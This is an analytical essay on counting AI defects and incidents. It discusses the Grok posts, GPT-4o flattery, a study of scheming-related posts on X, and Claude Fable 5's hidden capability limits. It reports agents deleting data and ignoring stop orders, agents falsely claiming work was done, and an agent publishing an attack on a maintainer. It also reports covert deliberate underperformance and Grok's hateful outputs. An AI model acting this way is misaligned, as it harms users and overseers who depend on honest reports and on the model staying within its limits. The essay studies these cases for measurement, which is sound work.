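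Existing databases count events differently, even though events look like the most concrete unit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* covers the May remarks. The database has two entries for July 8, *Incident 1146* on the praise of Hitler and *Incident 1198* on violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney. It therefore counts three incidents, although its editors could have filed the Stancil case as a variant.

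The OECD's monitor has at least four records of these episodes. One, *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), combines the May remarks with Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll, although xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected, according to The Decoder (2025). The July update is in a record dated July 6 and in another dated July 8, *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025). A record from August 1, *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025), combines the antisemitic posts with false claims about pictures from Gaza. A researcher who counted each OECD record as a separate incident would overstate the number of incidents in July and August.

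The two defects are easier to keep apart. In May, Grok changed the subject to South Africa, while in July it took on the extremism of the posts around it. Different instructions caused them, and reversing the May instruction did not prevent the July posts. They count as two defects because the count covers what models do rather than how the company works. Both could be traced to xAI's poor control over its prompts, which is a reasonable criticism of the company, especially since it had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

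The Stancil posts are harder to classify. They appeared on the same day as the praise of Hitler, and users reportedly asked for some of the violent content. The table treats them as part of the July defect because nobody has shown that xAI could have stopped either without also stopping the other.

### Why a version name is a poor key

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so versions are a less stable unit than they seem, though coders might prefer them because each has a name and a release date. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times without renaming it. When Musk announced an improved Grok on July 4, he gave no new version name, so users could not tell whether xAI had changed the weights, the prompt or both.

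A second problem is that entries in incident databases often omit the version. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database with those of AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and found that neither had a field for the application's version.

Incidents 1072 and 1146 list the systems involved as "Grok" and "X", while Incident 1198 names Grok 3. The database's page for *Grok 3* therefore lists only Incident 1198, which has two news reports. The other two incidents probably involved the same version and have 56 reports between them, so someone who looked up Grok 3 would miss nearly all of the coverage.

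Better reporting forms would help. Sidhu and colleagues propose one that requires the model's name and version, and they recommend that companies log version identifiers, configuration settings and every later change to safety layers or tools. Companies could fill in such a log from their own records, but outside coders usually can't, so many records would lack an identifier if they were identified by model version.

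### How software security counts

Software security has had to solve a similar problem. The CVE Program (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed security flaw an identifier, so that everyone who discusses the flaw knows which one is meant. Organizations called numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers. In a draft for comment, the CVE Program (2016) proposed to stop deciding the number of identifiers by type of vulnerability and to ask whether the flaws could be fixed independently. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026, and keep that principle. On counting, they provide that:

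- Different flaws that can be fixed independently should get different identifiers. If one flaw occurs only when another does, the two count as one.
- If it is uncertain whether two flaws can be fixed independently, they should get a single identifier.
- Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. If they don't share it, or if this is uncertain, each product should get its own.
- An identifier belongs to the flaw and not to the repair, and a flaw should get one whether or not a repair exists.

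The CVE rules cover only security flaws, so flattery would not receive an identifier, but the same counting method can be used for behavioral problems. It works well for system prompts because, as with code, a developer can delete individual lines. By this count, Grok had two defects.

The CVE test is whether one defect could have been repaired without the other, and it works less well for model weights. No particular set of numbers in a model contains its flattery, and retraining to remove one habit may remove or create others, so even the developer may not know whether a separate repair is possible until it has tried. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the rollback ended the excess flattery, the fueling of anger and the encouragement of impulsive actions. That single repair doesn't make them a single defect, just as a security update often closes many holes at once and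 each keeps its own identifier.

Coders need a substitute that they can observe. They can check whether any configuration, such as an earlier version or the same version with another prompt, clearly shows one behavior without the other. If one does, the behaviors are two defects. Suppose an assistant flatters users and also invents court decisions, and a retrained version does neither. If the assistant's predecessor invented decisions but didn't flatter anyone, coders make two records. For the GPT-4o update, no published evidence shows the model encouraging impulsive actions without flattering users, so coders make one record.

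A weakness of this substitute is that, with enough testing, almost any two behaviors will differ somewhere. A model might flatter people about their poems slightly more than about their business plans, and a later version might do the opposite. Coders should therefore describe each defect broadly enough that one set of test prompts would detect all its forms, and split a record only when a difference is too large to be due to chance.

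### Siblings with the same fault

Developers often sell several models from one family, some with identical or nearly identical weights. A fault in the model underlying both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would count as one defect under the CVE rule about shared code. A family's small and large models have different weights, but similar training data and reward signals can give them the same behavioral problem.

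The CVE rules would usually produce separate identifiers here, because they require them when it is unclear whether products share code, and outsiders rarely know what the models have in common. That is sensible in security, where each supplier has to repair its own product. But a developer with six sizes of one model would have six defects recorded for one behavior, largely because it hasn't published its training methods. The better default is to record a single defect when models from the same developer behave in the same way, and to list every affected version. Coders split the record if evidence of different causes appears. Models from different developers get separate records, since the developers make separate decisions about training and repair.

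This default can make a developer look better than it should when many of its models share a fault. For example, company A might sell one model with three different defects, while company B sells six models that all have the same defect.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 3 | 1 |
| Affected versions | 1 | 6 |
| Pairs of defect and version | 3 | 6 |

Company B looks better by the first measure and worse by the other two. The first measure better reflects how many separate things went wrong, and the third better reflects how much faulty product is on the market. Anyone who publishes a count of defects should also publish the pairs, which takes no extra work if the record includes the versions.

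### One record per defect

The defect is the best primary unit of those in the table. Outsiders can identify a defect, which they usually can't do with a checkpoint, and the count of defects doesn't grow with press coverage, as the count of events does. Coders have to judge where one defect ends and the next begins, and they will sometimes disagree. Each record also has fields for the other units, so a reader who prefers one of them can recount.

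| Field | May record | July record |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, in one testable sentence | Raises "white genocide" in answers about unrelated subjects | Adopts extremist views from the posts it answers |
| Events | May 14, 2025; a few hours | July 7–8, 2025; 16 hours |
| Product | Grok's replies on X | Grok's replies on X |
| Version | Probably Grok 3 | Probably Grok 3 |
| Checkpoint | Unknown | Unknown |
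| Layer at fault | System prompt, according to xAI | System prompt, according to xAI; weights possible |
| Layer repaired | System prompt | System prompt; filter |

The CVE rules allow a product to stay listed as "unknown" permanently if people suspect it is affected but nobody has investigated. Coders should likewise list each sibling model as affected, unaffected or unknown, and use "unknown" rather than guess.

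A layer is a part of the deployed configuration: the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools or the serving software. Coders may enter more than one layer, and should say whether the information came from the developer or an outsider. The July record lists a filter because Grok's account said, in a post quoted by NPR, that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X.

Existing classifications don't capture the cause xAI gave for each incident. The AI Incident Database uses software to label each incident by whether a human or an AI was the main cause. It labeled the May remarks "human" and "intentional", and the July posts "AI" and "unintentional". Those labels may be fair, but they don't show that xAI blamed the system prompt both times.

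### What a repair reaches

The layer at fault and the layer repaired need separate fields because developers often repair a different layer from the one that failed. Changing a prompt takes minutes, while retraining takes much longer. The layer developers choose to repair determines who benefits from the fix.

| Layer repaired | People using the repaired product | Customers who connect directly and write their own prompt | Copies of the weights run elsewhere |
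|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Filter | Yes | Only if the filter also covers them | No |
| Serving software | Yes | Yes, if they use the same servers | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, once they move to the new checkpoint | Only if the operator installs the new weights |

If the fault was only in the prompt, the "no" entries in the first row are harmless, since those customers never had the faulty instruction. This probably describes the May remarks. If the weights contributed to the July posts, anyone running the same checkpoint with a similar instruction to match a conversation's tone could see the same result, and xAI's fix on X would not help them.

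Grok 4 is a clearer example. Within days of its release, xAI found that when someone asked the model "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic in order to match them. According to an xAI statement quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, and then looked for the company's. The statement mentions no faulty instruction, and the tendency seems to come from the weights, with the search tool allowing the model to act on it. To fix the problem, xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

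Coders should enter "weights, probable" and "tools" as the layers at fault and "system prompt" as the layer repaired. A business that connected to Grok 4 with its own prompt would not have received the new line, so its customers might still have been getting Musk's opinions even after xAI had reported the problem as mitigated.

If a repair doesn't change a layer that was probably at fault, coders should mark the problem "mitigated" instead of "fixed" and keep the record open. Under this rule, the GPT-4o record would have stayed open as "mitigated" between the prompt change and the rollback.

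### When a defect comes back

A defect may disappear and then turn up again in a later version. The CVE rules leave numbering authorities a choice when an incomplete repair leaves some insecurity behind, since they may assign a new identifier or keep the old one. A count needs one answer, or two coders with the same evidence will reach different totals. The test prompts written for the original defect are the place to start. If they don't bring out the new behavior, it is a different defect. If they do, the cause decides:

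- **Same cause:** coders reopen the old record, add the new version and dates, and change "fixed" to "recurred".
- **Different cause, with evidence:** coders open a new record and link it to the old one.
- **Cause unknown:** coders reopen the old record and enter "possible recurrence".

The last rule keeps the total from rising just because a developer said nothing. It could also help a developer whose repairs keep failing, because a defect that returned five times would still count as one. The record should include the number of recurrences, and anyone who publishes a total should also publish a second that counts every possible recurrence as a new defect.

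Grok 4 produced a test case for these rules almost immediately. When people asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the July posts, and answered "MechaHitler". Grok had used the same word on July 8, but then it was adopting the views of a post in front of it, whereas Grok 4 was repeating something it had read about itself. The July test prompts would not have caught this. It is a new defect, linked to the July record because the answer came from jokes about the earlier posts. xAI fixed it by editing a different prompt file from the one it changed to fix the searches about Musk, so the two Grok 4 problems also count separately under the CVE principle. The surname answer probably isn't serious enough to include in the total.

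In March 2026 X began investigating racist and hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). xAI had called the July episode isolated, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. The March case is harder to count because the OECD's summary gives neither a cause nor a version, and doesn't establish whether Grok was again copying the tone of other posts or writing what users had asked for. Coders should attach the March posts to the July record as a possible recurrence, which leaves the total for Grok's hateful posts at one and the upper figure at two.

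## Public posts about scheming AI: when an anecdote becomes evidence

Grok posted its replies in public, and xAI confirmed that something had gone wrong. Most complaints about AI models are supported by much less evidence. Someone shares a screenshot of a private conversation, others repeat it, and nobody else can tell whether the exchange happened as shown. Coders who ignore such posts will miss real defects, but a count that includes them all will mostly measure what people like to share.

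In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to turn such posts into data. They identified 698 "scheming-related incidents" in posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

### What the study means by scheming

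Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. The pursuit is covert if the system conceals its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight, and the goals are misaligned if they differ from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers.

The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category broader than scheming itself. It covers behavior that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it, so meeting either half of the definition of scheming is enough. An agent qualifies if it openly ignores an order to stop, or if it claims to have saved a file when it hasn't. The researchers think some of their cases, mainly deceptions of users, meet the full definition, but concede that this is difficult to establish for any single incident.

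Coders counting defects should record what an observer could see, such as "deletes files after the user forbids it". They don't need the word "scheming", which assumes that the model has a goal.

### From three million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Some search terms were as general as "problem" and "plan", and the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

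Irrelevant posts, obvious errors and jailbreaks score 0 or 1, and a claim without evidence scores 2. A post scores 3 or 4 if it includes some evidence but an ordinary explanation remains plausible. The table gives the higher scores and the total for each possible cut-off.

| Score | What the post must show | Incidents with this score | Total if this is the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming-related behavior is likelier than a mundane cause; but the evidence is partial, the behavior minor or the source doubtful | 516 | 698 |
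| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of limited behavior, such as one unexpected action | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of misalignment over several steps or of notable concealment | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behavior, clearly strategic and covert | 0 | 0 |

About 74 percent of the incidents have the minimum score. If Opus 4.6 had scored every incident one point lower, the total would have been 182 incidents.

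The score also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior. A post with a score of 5 may report minor behavior with good evidence or serious behavior with a doubtful screenshot, and raising the cut-off above 5 excludes both. A codebook should score evidence and seriousness separately, so that readers can decide whether to include posts with weak evidence or minor behavior.

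### Forgeries, errors and duplicates

Under the scoring prompt, Opus 4.6 had to give a 0 to posts without a transcript and to jokes, memes, advertising and scams, where the researchers expected more forgeries. If it was unsure between two scores, it had to choose the lower one, and if it was unsure whether a post showed scheming or a mundane error, it had to assume an error. It also had to flag behavior from experiments, which the researchers then excluded.

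These rules probably removed many weak posts, but they can't authenticate a screenshot. A model that sees only the post can judge whether an image is plausible, but a competent forgery would pass that test. In one screenshot from the study, the model that summarizes Claude's reasoning for users appears to refuse to process coded text from Claude. The researchers discuss it as possible deception between models but say they could not verify it. They consider links to shared conversations much more reliable because users can't doctor them.

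Duplicates were another problem. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, then joined groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This left 690 groups, and a review of those with three or more posts raised the total to 698. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

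The review counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents. Two describe the deletion of a production database, two describe the wiping of a codebase, and one summarizes destructive actions by several products. The first four probably describe only two events. The database deletion also appears to be the one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the study used the dates of posts rather than events.

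The same review counted six posts about Claude deleting data as six incidents because each user had lost something different. In a count of defects, they would be at most one record.

### What a kappa of 0.77 shows

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.70. This measure penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. The researchers averaged the two ratings, after discussion if they differed by more than two points, and compared nine language models' ratings with this consensus. Opus 4.6 agreed with it most closely, with a kappa of 0.77.

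This doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was better than a human expert, because an average of two ratings contains less random error than either rating alone. Suppose a third expert, as reliable as the first two, had rated the same posts. If all three experts' scores have the same average and a variance of 1, the variance of the first two experts' average is (1 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.85. The third expert's expected kappa against that average is

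(2 × 0.70) / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.76

Opus 4.6 therefore did about as well as another expert would have done, which is still a good result.

The check is less informative about the decision between a 4 and a 5. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between those scores as small, but it determines whether a post counts. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, whereas only about one in 205 screened posts scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 unsuitable posts, about 450 of the 895 credible reports would be false positives. A sample of 52 is far too small to reveal an error rate that low. A better check would have experts rate a few hundred randomly chosen posts that scored 4, 5 or 6.

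### The fivefold rise

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether people talking more about the subject could explain the increase. Discussion grew much more slowly than incidents did, with a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first screening and a 1.3-fold rise in posts that combined AI with a negative reaction.

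In a regression, incidents grew by about 47 percent a month. The growth was still statistically significant after controlling for the volume of both kinds of posts, but the coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, or about 27 percent a month. More discussion may explain part of the rise, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

Other causes are still possible. The number of incidents that appear on X is roughly

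agent sessions × share of sessions with the behavior × share of those that users post with good evidence

If people used agents 2.5 times as much and became twice as likely to post a clear screenshot, reported incidents would rise fivefold without any change in how models behave. The controls don't measure either factor. Both could well have grown, since OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, appeared in November 2025 and several more capable models followed. A few widely shared stories may also have taught users what to screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these alternative explanations and say that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensities.

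According to the scoring prompt, scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should reliably indicate trends. But the 4.9-fold rise includes every incident that scored 5 or above, so it depends mainly on the weakest cases. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or above in five months, so a trend among the strongest cases would be hard to establish.

### Can many anecdotes make up for one?

Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025) criticized this kind of evidence before the study, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to find language in apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that scheming research should avoid the same mistakes.

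A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how an anecdote can mislead. The model is supposed to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model could not browse the web, did the browsing for it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this criticism, and their method addresses part of it. Their cases come from deployed products, and nobody had designed most of the situations to produce bad behavior. But the 698 anecdotes don't include the occasions on which the same models behaved well, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The posts are best used as leads, much as doctors use patients' reports of side effects. The researchers make a similar comparison with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report reactions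 to medicines.

Before coders record a public post as a defect rather than a lead, they need to know whether the transcript is authentic, the context complete and the behavior repeatable. Two well-known episodes show how the answers can differ.

### The agent that shamed a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. This is the only incident in the study with a score of 8.

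The text is certainly authentic, since the agent published it openly and linked to it in the discussion of its code, where outsiders such as Willison (2026) could read it. Its authorship is less certain, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives odds of 75 percent that the agent acted by itself, 20 percent that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human wrote the post or prompted it in a chat.

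Shambaugh's main evidence for autonomy is the account's pattern of activity. He found from public records that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the operator could still have sent the agent a message at any point. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, denied having ordered or read the post. The only available logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub, which hosts the code, so outsiders can't check the denial.

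The context is also incomplete. The operator released a file that described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Nobody has verified that this was the file in use, and the agent could edit it. The operator says the agent received little other guidance beyond short messages such as "respond how you want".

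Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the attack as going beyond these instructions, while Shambaugh thinks it was in line with them. His argument is stronger because telling an agent to "call things out" and refuse to stand down encourages public quarrels. That doesn't excuse the personal attack, but it weakens the case that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. The attack was also hardly covert, so this incident, the highest-scoring in the study, is scheming-related but probably not scheming.

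Reproducing the behavior is difficult because the operator switched between several models from different companies and did not identify the one that wrote the post. A tester could still give the published file to agents running on various models, have a maintainer reject their code, and count the personal attacks. Running the same test with OpenClaw's default file would show how much the instructions contributed. Without such a test, coders can't assign a defect to any developer, but they can record an incident because the post targeted a real person's reputation.

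### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, a 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults. Gemini replied that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He told reporters that the message had scared him for more than a day, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

This transcript is about as well authenticated as a private conversation can be. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the user shared screenshots and a direct link to the conversation. Google told CBS News that the response had violated its policies and that the company had taken action to prevent similar ones.

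There is more doubt about the context. Some people online suggested that the student had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied. Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether this was possible. *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, a post on Google's developer forum, claims that the student accidentally pasted extra text from an online test just before the hostile reply. The post is a weak source, but even if the claim is true, an accidental paste is ordinary use. A hidden instruction to insult the user would be different, and a shared link may not show every setting that affected a reply.

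The case doesn't show that the behavior is repeatable. Google called the episode an isolated incident specific to that conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. PPC Land describes screenshots of more hostile drafts that appeared when someone continued the exchange by objecting to the message. These drafts are poor evidence of a general tendency, because the first hostile message was still part of the conversation and a language model tends to produce text similar to what came before. A proper test would replay the student's messages in a new conversation, stop just before the hostile reply, and generate the next answer many times.

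Google's admission establishes less than OpenAI's did for GPT-4o, because Google confirmed only one output and denied that it was part of a pattern. The AI Incident Database correctly lists the episode as an incident.

### A ladder of evidence

Each step in this ladder answers a question that the step before it leaves open.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Effect on the record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
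| Bare screenshot | Somebody claims that the output occurred | Lead only | Coded text in Claude's reasoning |
| Shared log, public record or developer's confirmation of the output | The output occurred | Incident, if it caused harm or near harm | Gemini's message; the matplotlib post |
| Independent repetition | The configuration tends to behave this way | Defect, if it passes the other tests | June 2023 GPT-4 skips its reasoning (repeatable, but not serious) |
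| Developer's confirmation of a tendency | The same, sometimes with a cause | Defect, if it passes the other tests | GPT-4o's flattery |

Independent repetition means that someone unconnected with the first report reproduced the behavior in a new conversation and stated the number of attempts. They must have used the same model version and as much of the original configuration as possible. Either independent repetition or the developer's confirmation that the model has the tendency is enough. A developer's denial doesn't invalidate a successful repetition, since the developer has an interest in the answer.

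This rule sets a stricter standard for incidents than the AI Incident Database, which accepts publicly documented allegations. Under this rule, any of the 698 incidents that rest only on a screenshot count as leads. The study's researchers had Opus 4.6 record the type of evidence in each post during scoring, so they could publish the number of incidents that rest only on screenshots.

One objection is that the ladder favors people who can share their conversations. Programmers often can't publish logs from their employers' systems, and people in distress may not want to publish anything. Several screenshots from unrelated users can partly make up for missing logs. If each of six reports has a 30 percent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are false is 0.3^6, or less than 0.1 percent. But errors are not independent when people imitate a viral post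 or misread similar output. Coders should therefore open a candidate record when they find several similar screenshots, but count the behavior as repeated only if at least two unrelated users supply logs of it in the same version. The six posts about Claude deleting data make a good candidate, but testers would also have to rule out misunderstandings.

### A grave output that nobody can repeat

Gemini's message is hard to classify because it could have seriously harmed a vulnerable reader, but a single output is weak evidence of how often the model produces such messages. If n replays of the conversation produce no such message, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, or about 0.3 percent for 1,000 replays.

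Even much lower rates matter for a popular product. If a service handles 10 million homework conversations a day and one in a million ends with such a message, ten people a day would receive one. But a tester would need about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

When a grave output is authenticated but unrepeated, coders should record the incident and keep the possible defect outside the total, on a separate list of such outputs. One occurrence proves that the rate was above zero in that configuration, which is a reason to count it as a defect. But almost any bad output may have a rate above zero, so a total that included every one would depend on how many conversations people had and which ones they published. Coders also couldn't tell from one occurrence whether the model, an unusual setting or a hidden instruction had caused it.

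An entry on that list needs the full text, the date, the version if known, the log, the number of attempts to repeat the output and the highest rate of occurrence consistent with those attempts. If another user gets a similar message in an unrelated conversation with the same version and supplies the log, coders move the entry into the count. The entry stays open even if the developer says it has taken action, because nobody can test a fix without being able to reproduce the behavior.

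## Changes that developers did not announce

An **unacknowledged fix** occurs when tests show that a defect has disappeared, but the developer has not publicly confirmed or explained the change. Testers who can reproduce a defect can also notice when it stops. Sometimes the developer explains why, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the developer says nothing, coders have to work out whether it repaired the model, a different model is now answering, or the difference is due to chance.

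In two well-documented cases, users did not get what they thought they had asked for. The developers' own documents show how much they had disclosed and when.

### ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, described a router that OpenAI had recently added to ChatGPT. The router chooses between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI gave no start date but wrote that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

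lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates users' discovery of the switching to September 27 and claims that technical data from ChatGPT showed messages going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. Turley said that messages on sensitive and emotional topics could go to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for them, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off.

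The Decoder reads Turley's statement as extending the system from acute distress to any sensitive topic, but the change was smaller than this suggests because OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. OpenAI's earlier post did not say that some messages would go to a special GPT-5 model, or that users would have to ask which model was answering. OpenAI had therefore announced the system only in part, and "previously undisclosed" is too strong a description.

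OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* first mention the routing on October 3. By then, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to respond better to people in distress, and it started sending their conversations to that model if they had selected a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

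Routing can make a defect appear fixed when the model has not changed. Suppose a tester found in August 2025 that GPT-4o encouraged distressed users to avoid their families. In October, the same messages in ChatGPT might get good answers because ChatGPT was routing them to GPT-5 Instant. Customers who used GPT-4o through the API could still encounter the defect, since OpenAI had announced the routing only for ChatGPT. Coders should enter "mitigated" and name the router as the layer repaired.

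### Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published a 319-page system card. One paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes, described limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure that trains them. Users would not see these limits, and no other model would take over. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective by one of several methods:

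- changing the prompt;
- using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs;
- applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average organization, the limits would affect roughly 30 percent or more of their traffic (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be lower if they used it more than average.

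The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), did not mention these limits. It described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). In the post, Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever one of those safeguards intervened. Someone who read only the post would probably have concluded that all of Fable 5's new restrictions were visible.

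Researchers objected within hours. By the next afternoon, Goldman (2026) had reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company would make the limits visible. Anthropic explained, in a statement Willison (2026) later reproduced, that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

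The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on June 11. In the apps, an Opus model now answers the affected requests and the user gets a notice. Customers who connect directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer. The hidden version ended no later than June 12, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

The revised card omits the original paragraph, so a coder who reads only the current version will miss the methods and the 0.03 percent estimate. News reports are an unreliable substitute. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, which the original paragraph explicitly ruled out. Coders should save a dated copy of every document they rely on.

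### Can intended conduct be a defect?

Anthropic intended this behavior in Fable 5, whereas "defect" usually suggests a mistake. Companies are also entitled to decide what their products do. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company had published the policy, though not prominently. Counting every unwelcome restriction as a defect would also mean counting refusals to write malware.

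But the working definition doesn't mention intent, and the hidden limits both restricted answers and concealed the restriction. An engineer's evident interest was in either a full answer or an open refusal, which would have let her take her question elsewhere. If she got a deliberately weakened answer instead, she had no reason to look elsewhere and might spend weeks building a training system on a poor design. The paragraph in the system card would not have protected her, because it warned that some answers would be weaker without identifying which.

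Deliberate conduct should therefore count if the developer conceals it from the user during the exchange and it passes the other tests. Fable 5's limits meet these conditions because the model was on general release, the requests were ordinary work for the people who made them, Anthropic confirmed the tendency, and a weakened design could cause more than annoyance. Coders should record one defect and mark it "deliberate", so that readers who reserve "defect" for mistakes can exclude it. They should leave actual harm as "unknown", because no outsider seems to have published a weakened answer. Anthropic had expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended limit, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

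The ChatGPT routing is a weaker case. OpenAI concealed less, since ChatGPT would name the model on request, and OpenAI chose the substitute model to give better answers. Some subscribers disliked those answers, but dislike alone doesn't show a serious consequence, so the routing is a candidate record until someone documents one.

### Repeating the same prompts

The most direct way to detect a change is to save prompts that bring out a behavior and run them again later. Suppose an assistant fails 12 of 200 trials in May and 2 of 200 in July. The failure rates are 6 percent and 1 percent, and the rate for both months together is 14 in 400, or 3.5 percent. The usual test statistic is

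z = (0.06 − 0.01) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in less than 1 percent of such comparisons. Two failures is a small number for this approximation, so Fisher's exact test is safer. It gives about 1.1 percent. This is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the developer intended it. A tester who tracks 100 unrelated behaviors should also expect about one result like this by chance.

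The July trials also do not show that the defect is gone. Two failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, half the original rate. Even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty prompts repeated ten times each provide less information than 200 different prompts, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. If all the trials come from one account while the developer is running an A/B test, they may all go to the same version of the model.

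Where a dated version of a model is available, testers should test it alongside the undated name that the developer keeps updating. OpenAI's release notes for March 2025, for example, describe a new GPT-4o snapshot under the undated name "chatgpt-4o-latest", with a dated model to follow some weeks later. If failures stop under the undated name but continue under the dated one, the developer has probably changed the model behind the undated name. If they stop under both at once, the cause is more likely something the two share, such as a filter or the serving software.

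### Comparing everything an API returns

Testers can also look for change without choosing a behavior in advance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two samples of answers to the same prompts through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and test whether both could have come from the same model. To compare two answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

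distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

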